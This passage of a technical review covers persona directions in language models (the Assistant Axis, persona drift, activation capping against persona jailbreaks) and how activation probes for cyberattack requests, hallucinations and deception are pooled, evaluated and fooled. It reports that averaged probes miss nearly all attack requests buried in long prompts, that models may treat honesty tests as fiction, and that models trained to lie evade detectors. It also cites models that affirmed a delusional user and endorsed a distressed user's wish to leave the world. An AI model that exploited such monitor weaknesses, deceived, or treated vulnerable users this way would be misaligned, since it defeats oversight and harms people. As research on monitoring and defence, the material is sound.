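The researchers studied three open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and pirate. Each role had five system prompts, instructions placed before the conversation that told the model to play the role. Under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 replies per role. A second language model judged whether each reply took on the role fully, partly (still identifying as an AI) or not at all.

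To get a role vector, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's residual-stream activations over all tokens of the replies that took on the role. They collected replies from the default Assistant to the same questions, using either no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". At each layer, the Assistant Axis is

v = m_default − m̄_roles,

where m_default is the average activation for the default Assistant and m̄_roles is the average of the vectors for fully played roles. A reply scores high if its activations lie toward the default Assistant and low if they lie toward the average character. Since all the characters answered the same questions, the topics of the questions largely cancel out.

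The idea for the axis came from the role vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 of them, because a role could produce one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play. Their first principal component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end, on a scale where the lowest-scoring role is at 0 and the highest at 1. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

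At the middle layer of each model, the cosine between v and the first component was above 0.71. That is far higher than expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two directions could still be almost 45 degrees apart. In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest, so the researchers recommend using the mean difference.

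Together, the components of this persona space account for only 19–34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the replies' content and syntax. Some of that variance can also affect the score where it overlaps with v.

### Persona vectors and finetuning

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method starts with a short description of one trait, which a language model turns into opposed pairs of system prompts and a set of questions likely to bring the trait out. For "impolite", each pair has one prompt for harsh replies and one for polite replies. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes the vector v_t for a trait t as the difference between the mean activations of replies that express the trait and those of replies that don't, after averaging each reply's activations over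 its tokens.

A low score on the "impolite" vector therefore means fairly specifically that the reply resembles the polite ones, while a low score on the Assistant Axis means only that the reply resembles an average of very different characters. Lu and colleagues also made vectors for 240 traits. In Qwen, the Assistant Axis was close to the vectors for traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" and far from those for "enigmatic" and "dramatic". Some of these traits describe writing style as much as character.

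Chen and colleagues intended persona vectors for monitoring as well as steering. A monitor that must give a warning before the model replies has no reply tokens to average over, so it must score the prompt. It could do this at the colon before Claude's turn, where emotion scores predicted the tone of the reply.

The vectors can also track finetuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. With the same texts before and after, the shift is

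Δs = v_t·(h̄_after − h̄_before),

where h̄ is the average activation on those texts. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that their vectors predict and control the changes in personality that narrow finetuning produces.

As with the emotion vectors, this comparison assumes that the vector keeps its meaning through training, and some evidence supports this. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early in a model's pretraining still steered the finished chat model. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma before and after its training as an assistant, using the same replies, and found that the first components of the two versions had a cosine of 0.93.

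Intervening during finetuning gives stronger evidence than observing a shift in scores. Models trained on bad advice in one field can become harmful in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing these directions from the activations throughout finetuning reduced broadly misaligned replies from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the harm spread.

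### Drift by type of conversation

Lu and colleagues tracked a model's position on the Assistant Axis through conversations in which another language model played the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist, and philosophical questions about AI. For each of these four subjects, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under test had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the reply's tokens and over all conversations that reached that turn, then projected the average onto the axis.

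The paper plots the results as curves and gives no summary numbers. Scores in coding conversations stayed within the Assistant's usual range, apart from slight drift, as did most scores in writing conversations. Scores in therapy and philosophy conversations ended much lower. This broad pattern appeared in all three models and with all three simulated users (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

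The latest user message seems to affect a reply's score more than the model's previous position does, even though the word "drift" implies a gradual move away from a starting point. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the score of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variance in the score, but only 10% of the variance in how much the score changed from the previous reply.

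These figures fit a model that carries nothing over from turn to turn. Suppose a score depends only on the latest message and random noise, and the message explains 65% of the score's variance. If the scores predicted from consecutive messages correlate at 0.5, the latest message explains only about 12% of the variance in the change between turns. Scores would fall steadily if the user's messages became steadily more emotional. A feedback loop could still develop, because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply.

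Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the score high. It fell when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on itself, or demanded to know what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out". It also fell when they asked for prose in a particular voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one. A model that writes ironic prose on request is doing what an assistant should do, so a low score there is poor evidence that it has lost the persona.

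Coding may also be less stable than the curves suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long, multi-step coding sessions, with large differences among the 23 models tested. In some models, it began almost immediately. The benchmark measures behaviour instead of activations, and the drift was mostly in behaviour that depends on identity or register (how formal or technical the language is). The sessions contained work by Claude, so other models may have partly picked up its register.

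### Choosing a baseline

A raw score of 3 means little, since the zero point and unit of a projection are arbitrary. Lu and colleagues reasonably start by comparing scores with the default Assistant's range, but that range comes from single answers to a fixed list of questions. An ordinary first reply to someone in distress may score lower than an answer about statistics. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the first principal component, some therapy and philosophy conversations started with lower scores than the others. To measure drift, researchers should compare a reply's score with the scores of the default Assistant's replies to similar messages at the start of a conversation.

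A more direct test would be to send the model a message from turn 12 as the start of a new conversation. If the reply scored just as low, the earlier turns would not be needed to explain the fall. This would work for only some messages, because others, such as "You're still hedging", make little sense without their context.

The baseline also changes with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis in 31 languages for Qwen, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, but the cosine between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so chance differences between runs can't explain most of the gap between Swahili and English.

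The default Assistant scored lower on the English axis in languages that make up a smaller share of web text. The score could therefore fall sharply when a conversation switches from English to Swahili, even if the model is behaving as its normal Swahili-speaking Assistant. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default in such languages is closer to role-play, which would fit earlier reports that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) succeed more often in them. But a low score could also mean that the axis fits those languages poorly.

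### What a turn average hides

Averaging the activations over a reply and then projecting the result onto the axis gives the same number as projecting each token and averaging the scores. Both methods discard the distribution of the scores. Ten tokens that each score 0.5 have an average of 0.5, and so do nine tokens at 0 and one at 5. If a low score marks departure from the Assistant, a reply with a slightly unusual tone throughout can have the same average as a normal reply with one alarming sentence. Reporting the lowest scores or the share of tokens below a threshold would help distinguish these cases. Deception detectors use other ways of combining token scores.

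A reply's average score also depends on its mix of tokens. Suppose code tokens score 8 and ordinary prose tokens score 5. A reply that is 60% code averages 6.8, and a reply that is 20% code averages 5.6. The second average is 1.2 lower, although each kind of token scores the same in both replies.

The drift curves also average over conversations, and some conversations end before others. If those that end early tend to score high, the curve will fall as they drop out, even if the score stays constant within each conversation. Lu and colleagues left out turns with fewer than ten conversations, which removes the noisiest points but not this effect.

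### Separating persona from topic and style

To limit such confounds, Lu and colleagues asked every character the same questions when building the axis, used three simulated users to reduce the influence of any one model's tendencies, and had people check that the conversations read naturally. These steps don't separate persona from topic in the drift measurements, because the four kinds of conversation differ in topic by design. Reply style also varied with character when the axis was built, since a pirate and a consultant answer the same question in different words.

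In Nadaf's method, the model writes a reply under a neutral prompt, then reads that reply twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as careful. Because the reply is identical both times, its words can't explain the difference between the two sets of activations. The difference could still contain information about the prompt that has nothing to do with taking on a persona, because the model can attend to the word "reckless" while reading the reply.

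Nadaf built sets of directions for persona, style and topic in this way and measured how much they overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The persona directions overlapped with the style directions at 0.18 and with the topic directions at 0.10. Random sets would overlap at about 0.002, so persona was largely distinct from style but not independent of it. These figures are for recklessness in one model, and the overlap could be much larger for the Assistant Axis, which contrasts a consultant's way of writing with a bard's.

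### Low scores and harmful replies

If the axis measures something important about character, low scores should predict bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues had each model play one of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, with ten questions per role. They then continued each of the 2,750 conversations with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Models gave harmful answers more often when their first reply had scored lower (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.39–0.52).

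Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for 15–27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers. Replies at the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers, while replies at the other end were sometimes followed by harmful answers and sometimes by harmless ones, so the score predicts harmless answers better than harmful ones. For example, the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

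The instruction to play a demon can both lower the first score and make the second answer harmful, even if the answer doesn't depend on the activation along the axis. *Representation Without Control* (2026) shows how misleading such a correlation can be, using a direction for whether a gain or loss was realised or only on paper. A rise of one standard deviation in the score predicted a wager 84 Swiss francs larger, but after controls for the prompts' wording and content, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Testing Lu and colleagues' correlation in a similar way would require comparing replies by the same character or changing the activations directly.

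### Limiting activations along the axis

Without steering, jailbreaks that assign a model a harmful persona succeeded 65–89% of the time. Steering toward the Assistant made models resist these jailbreaks. Often the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

Constant steering pushes every activation, including those that are already normal. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation h only if its score falls below a limit τ:

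h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v here has length 1. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (0, 2.5) and τ = 4. The score is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which is 2 too low, so the rule adds 2v and h becomes (1.2, 4.1). The new score is 4, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. If the score had been 5, the rule would have left h alone.

The researchers applied the limit at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The best setting cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping along the first principal component was less effective. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using these same evaluations, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller. Capping would probably do the most damage when the model has to speak as a fictional character,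 and none of the four capability tests requires that.

The best limit lay close to the default Assistant's average score, so applying it must also alter many ordinary Assistant activations. It would alter even more in other languages, because Yoo and colleagues found that the average default activation was above the English limit in English but below it in the other 30 languages.

Lu and colleagues also replayed troubling conversations with capping. They kept the user's messages the same, so the topic can't explain the differences in the replies. In one conversation, Qwen had told a user with delusions about AI consciousness that they were "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped model recognised signs of serious distress. These cases are good evidence that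 activation along the axis affects how a model treats vulnerable users, though the researchers picked them as illustrations.

### What a fall in the score leaves open

The prediction and intervention results together make the persona interpretation plausible. A conversation in which Qwen played a broker of insider information also fits this interpretation. Qwen's score was low at first and recovered as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but after the recovery it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

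Models can move away from the Assistant in different ways. When Lu and colleagues steered models in that direction, Qwen tended to invent a human life story, while Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose. We can't tell from a low score alone which of these changes has happened, or whether only the style is different.

A model may also keep its Assistant character while adding another on top. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined this with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions, called features, from a very large set. In Gemma-3-4B, they compared the features active when the model replied as the Assistant, played a role or wrote a story. At an early, a middle and a late layer, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with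 the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. The model therefore seems to keep much of the Assistant when it plays a role, adding features for tone and subject matter, but not when it writes characters in a story.

Suppose the Assistant's features contribute 6 to the projection. If the model takes on a role whose features contribute −4, the projection falls to 2 even though the Assistant's features are intact. It would also fall to 2 if the Assistant's features shrank to a third of their strength and nothing replaced them. The projection is the same in both cases, but only the second fits the description that the model has left its persona.

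Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the Assistant's detached way of writing from immersion in a role or story. These features sometimes became active when users expressed strong emotions to the ordinary Assistant, which then behaved theatrically. The researchers regard this as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. Gemma entered the state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B entered it gradually over several turns. Either pattern could produce the gradual decline in Lu and colleagues' curves, because the curves average many conversations, and sudden switches at different turns would average out to a gradual decline.

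## Deception and hallucination detectors that combine token scores

A detector combines a probe's token scores into one verdict on the whole text. This step is called pooling, and the choice of rule can reverse the verdict. In tests at Google DeepMind, a linear probe missed 99% of the cyberattack requests in very long prompts when the researchers averaged its scores, but missed under 2% when they took the highest value of a moving average. Pooling doesn't show what the scores measure. Deception probes have reached an AUROC above 0.95, but they may partly detect text about deception. Error probes may partly repeat information in the model's output probabilities.

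### From many scores to one

Suppose a text has n tokens and token t has the score s_t = w·h_t. Mean pooling averages the scores, maximum pooling keeps the highest one, and last-token pooling uses only s_n. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also considers softmax-weighted pooling, an average in which high-scoring tokens count for more:

s = Σ exp(s_t) s_t / Σ exp(s_t),

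where Σ is the sum over all tokens. Attention pooling learns how much each token should count. It replaces the weight exp(s_t) with exp(q·h_t), where q is a second vector that the researchers fit together with w. Another rule averages the scores in every short run of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest of these averages.

As an example, take a text whose five tokens score 0, 1, 4, 0 and 0, and add more tokens that all score 0.

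| Pooling rule | 5 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Softmax-weighted | 3.67 | 1.42 | 0.21 |
| Highest average of two neighbours | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a long document, the mean and the softmax-weighted average fall toward zero, so one harmful sentence can go undetected. Attention pooling can dilute the score in the same way, because exp(q·h_t) is never zero and many small weights can add up to more than one large weight. The last token scores 0 here, but in a real model its activation can contain information from the whole text.

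Researchers also have to decide which tokens to pool. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the chosen tokens the detection mask. If the mask covers only the model's reply, the user's words can affect the detector's output only if the reply's activations retain information about them.

### How length changes the verdict

With maximum pooling, each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the detector flags a harmless text of n tokens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. To flag only 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, the researcher would have to raise the threshold until each token's chance of exceeding it fell to about 0.001%.

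Neighbouring tokens often have similar activations, so their false alarms are not independent. If scores rose and fell together in blocks of ten, a 1,000-token text would have only 100 independent chances of a false alarm, and the rate would fall back to 10%. Assuming independent tokens therefore overestimates the false-alarm rate, but the rate still grows with length.

Differences in text length can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a probe gives every token a random score, and maximum pooling scores each text by its highest token score. If the deceptive texts in a test set have 1,000 tokens each and the honest ones have 100, any of the 1,100 tokens in a deceptive-honest pair is equally likely to have the highest score. The deceptive text therefore scores higher with probability 1,000/1,100, which gives the probe an AUROC of about 0.91.

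Mean pooling also has this problem. If harmless tokens have independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 tokens and about 0.03 over 1,000. A threshold 0.1 above the usual average would flag 16% of harmless 100-token texts but fewer than 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token texts. Researchers using any of these rules need to set and test the threshold on texts of the same length as those the detector will score.

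### Attack requests in very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, they fitted most of the probes and chose every threshold on short prompts. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts padded with whole code repositories. Some of these prompts were close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The attack request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

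| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The moving average in the second row weights each token's score and the previous average equally, so one isolated high score has less effect than a run of them. The probe in the fourth row has 20 weight vectors. It takes the highest score for each vector and adds these 20 maximums, each of which tends to rise with text length. Kramár and colleagues write that attention pooling flags too many harmless long prompts, but in their results it flagged none of them and missed most attacks, as expected from dilution.

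They preferred the last probe in the table, which computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Within each window, a token's weight is set relative to only nine others, however much code surrounds it. An ordinary attention probe did about as well when they trained it on long prompts, but that training took 22 times as much compute.

The moving-average rule also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8% for the mean. But the moving-average rule missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, while the mean missed 63%.

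Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model that classifies prompts. They use the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and send the remaining prompts to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

For this purpose, a score needs to be reliable only near the thresholds. The preferred probe also passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so it has no single direction in the original activation space. Researchers therefore can't use it as an axis the way they use the Assistant Axis.

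### Moving a direction to other tokens

Many researchers fit a direction at one position and then apply it at every position, for instance to colour each word of a transcript. Sadeghi and Becker tested this practice with their truthfulness and sentiment directions, originally fitted at the last token of each text. They kept the same fitting method but scored every token of the answer or review and took the maximum.

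On truthfulness, AUROC fell by 0.05 in LLaMA, 0.09 in Qwen and 0.10 in Gemma. In Gemma, the share of pairs in which a false answer outranked a true one therefore rose from about 3% to 13%. On sentiment, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.08. When Sadeghi and Becker instead averaged the activations of each text and refitted the direction to these averages, AUROC fell by at most 0.016 on truthfulness. It rose slightly on sentiment, but not significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that it rose because sentiment is spread over a whole review.

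Activations in the middle of a text have different class averages and a different spread from those at the last token, so a discriminant direction's noise correction, fitted at the last token, can add noise at earlier ones. The first half of an answer is also often neither true nor false, so there may be nothing to measure yet. Maximum pooling then selects the token with the largest erroneous score. A direction fitted to individual tokens from all positions might well work better with maximum pooling, but Sadeghi and Becker didn't fit one.

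### Labels on the tokens themselves

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, labeled individual tokens. They asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date, citation or similar entity. They labeled every token of an unsupported entity as positive and every token outside entities as negative. A single token's score therefore has a much clearer meaning than it would if each label covered a whole answer, because the labels define what a high score at that position should indicate.

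The label can still be too broad. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained the probe with two penalties:

(1 − ω) × (penalty for each token) + ω × (penalty for the highest token in each entity).

Suppose the probe gives three tokens of a false entity probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the first two tokens each add −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, while the third adds −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first but later only has to score one token in a false entity highly. For a supported entity, all the tokens must still score low.

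On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe distinguished false entities from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. It did equally well on medical questions, a type absent from its training data. On short trivia answers by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, the model's output entropy did slightly better than the probe (0.94 versus 0.92). Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so the choice of training text matters here, as it did for Gemini.

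The detectors also worked on text by other models. In tests of a stronger detector, which adds small trainable parts called LoRA adapters to the model, AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on the model's own answers. This suggests that a high score mostly reflects how doubtful a name or date appears to the model processing the text. The score does not need to depend on a sign of guessing found only inside the model that wrote the answer.

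The linear probe still separated correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, which have no entities to label, with an AUROC of 0.86 for the larger Llama. But Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score, so if incorrect solutions tend to be longer, length could explain some of that success.

Claude's labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. In texts where the researchers had planted errors, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, and the probe may also have learned some of Claude's labeling tendencies.

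With a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe caught about 65% of the false ones in the larger Llama's long answers, and the version with adapters caught 72%. Those rates are per entity, so an answer with 20 correct entities would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the model and made it decline to answer as soon as any token's score exceeded the threshold. This raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

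*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes capture only shallow patterns and replaces them with a neural network that scores each token. Even if such a network detected hallucinations better, it would not give researchers a better axis, for the same reason as in Gemini. The adapters Obeso and colleagues used also alter the model whose activations the probe is supposed to measure.

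### Probes for strategic deception

Names and dates can be checked against outside sources, but deception also depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, so labels are harder to get. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built linear probes for strategic deception that score every token and average the scores. Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives their AUROCs as between 0.96 and 0.999. However, the probes sometimes fired on text about deception when there was no intent to deceive.

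Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether anyone has the labelled examples needed to test a deception probe. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A stick insect doesn't meet this definition because it misleads predators without trying to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be producing a fixed response to the name, without trying to influence what Alice believes.

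Test scenarios often leave unclear whether a model intends to deceive. In one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, a model plays a trading bot that can trade on an insider tip. If it does, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the bot can lie. But the model may have interpreted the prompt as a request to play a dishonest character, in which case it does not intend to deceive the actual user.

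Smith and colleagues found signs that models treat some tests as fiction. They asked four Google models whether prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, looked like prompts from real use. Three of the four judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts by real developers. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed AI safety research. In response to one MASK prompt that cast it as a secret service agent, it described its own posture and expression between the lies. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about plausibility may itself arouse suspicion, so a model may not have considered plausibility while playing the role.

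A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make the model give up this identity. They think the prompt changed the model's belief, which would make "I am Qwen" a sincere mistake. If so, a researcher who labelled the statement a lie would be training or testing the probe with a wrong label.

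A probe fitted to role-played lies might also detect real scheming, but a high AUROC on role-played lies is weak evidence that it would.

### Intent or topic

A probe that reacts to deception as a topic can still have an excellent AUROC if the honest texts in the test never mention deception. The Gemini results show how large a topic effect can be. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. This happened even though its training data included harmless cybersecurity prompts.

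To separate the two readings for deception, researchers would need honest texts about fraud or lying and deceptive texts that contain no such language. The pooling rule also affects the result. If the detector averages token scores, a probe for the topic would give a high average to an honest explanation of confidence tricks, because every sentence deals with deception, while one deliberate lie would barely raise the average of a long and otherwise accurate report.

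Labelling texts by the model's written reasoning would not solve the problem. Smith and colleagues point out that if every text labelled deceptive contains an explicit plan to deceive, a probe can succeed by detecting the language of planning. Such a probe could miss a model that deceives without writing down a plan.

Some researchers instead try to detect lying, which they define as stating something the model itself believes to be false. Liars' Bench, a set of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), uses this definition. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liars' Bench showed existing detectors do not generalize from one type of lie to another.

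Hopkins and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors that were fine-tuned whole models rather than linear probes. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and trained models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types of lie in the training data, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 for other types. Training on false denials of one ability helped to detect deliberate underperformance at chess, while training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. The result isn't direct evidence about linear probes, but it shows that a detector can score 0.95 on familiar types of lie without having learned a general concept of lying.

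Their labels were also unstable, and about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. In some of the original cases, a hint from the user had apparently changed the model's answer at random, but the first labelling method had counted this as the model agreeing with the user against its own belief.

Cooney provides more direct evidence about probes by comparing models whose prompts led them to lie with 13 models trained to lie. The trained models' written reasoning was evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors did better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. One plausible explanation is that a prompt that calls for lying leaves traces in the reply's activations that a probe can detect, while a model trained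 to lie needs no such prompt. Training might also have changed how the models represent their own lies, so the drop in performance alone doesn't prove that the probes were detecting instructions.

### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

A language model often gives its chosen token a lower probability when it is about to make a mistake. A probe that only recovers this uncertainty from the activations could detect mistakes, but it would provide no information beyond what is already in the output. Carmichael measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for output confidence.

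Carmichael first predicted each token's loss from the highest probability the model gave to any next token and the length of the activation. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in a Wikipedia text. Carmichael labelled a token positive if its loss was higher than predicted, then fitted a linear probe to these labels. Finally, Carmichael calculated the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, after removing what the two original predictors could account for.

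In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation between probe scores and loss was 0.51 before the correction and 0.29 after it. Also accounting for the entropy of the output lowered it to 0.21. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation length removed an average of 60% of the correlation (range 44% to 76%).

The remaining correlation varied greatly between models. It was 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 3B but only 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B, which Carmichael regards as close to the limit of detection. In Pythia, a family of models trained in nearly the same way at different sizes, it was about 0.10 in the three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the six with other configurations. In one of those three, the correlation reached 0.31 early in training, then mostly disappeared while the model's predictions continued to improve.

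The title overstates the evidence for architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same activation size, but their correlations were 0.31 and 0.09. Carmichael attributes the difference to training and concludes that architecture matters among models trained the same way. Even within Pythia, any model with the same number of layers as the three weak ones also has the same number of heads, so we can't tell which of the two is responsible.

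The practical gain also looks small. When the GPT-2 probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of tokens, the probe caught errors that the confidence monitor missed, and these made up 14.9% of all errors. The figure would be 13.0% for a monitor that ranked tokens independently of confidence. On three question-answering tests, it was usually between 10.9% and 13.4% for the probes, but Carmichael didn't calculate what random flags would catch there. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing.

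The 60% figure comes from predicting loss on Wikipedia text, so it may not hold for probes that detect false names or lies. On long answers, the probe that Obeso and colleagues trained clearly captured something beyond output entropy, because it ranked false entities much better than entropy did. But their comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.87 came from uncertainty that the output already reveals. One way to find out would be to compare false and supported entities that the model produced with equal confidence.

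## Evaluation awareness and instruction conflicts, where surface features explain part of the score

The wording and layout of a prompt can account for much of a probe's accuracy, just as the model's output confidence can. In one experiment, a probe meant to detect tests flagged 94.5% of ordinary user requests after a researcher turned them into exam-style questions. In another, a classifier given only a few facts about each prompt predicted with 80% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. A probe on the activations reached 97%, but only the 17-point difference can count as evidence about the model's internal state.

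### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be labeled a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

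| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorize arbitrary labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence, although that probe also learned most of the random labels.

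Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Perhaps the probe was more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is often enough to guess the part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the representation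 and the probe, so subtracting it doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

A control task is most useful when it preserves the shortcut a probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have predicted success from an activation's position, because some positions had higher success rates than others. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate intact. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone does not explain their scores.

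### What other controls can rule out

| Control | Procedure | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | Shuffle the labels, then fit and test the probe again | Accuracy due to overfitting or to errors in the test procedure |
| Random directions | Score the same texts along arbitrary directions | Separation that almost any direction would produce |
| Length or keywords | Classify the texts by their length or words | An explanation by that cue alone |
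| Known input features | Predict the label from everything the researchers varied in the prompt | An explanation by those features, as far as the classifier can combine them |

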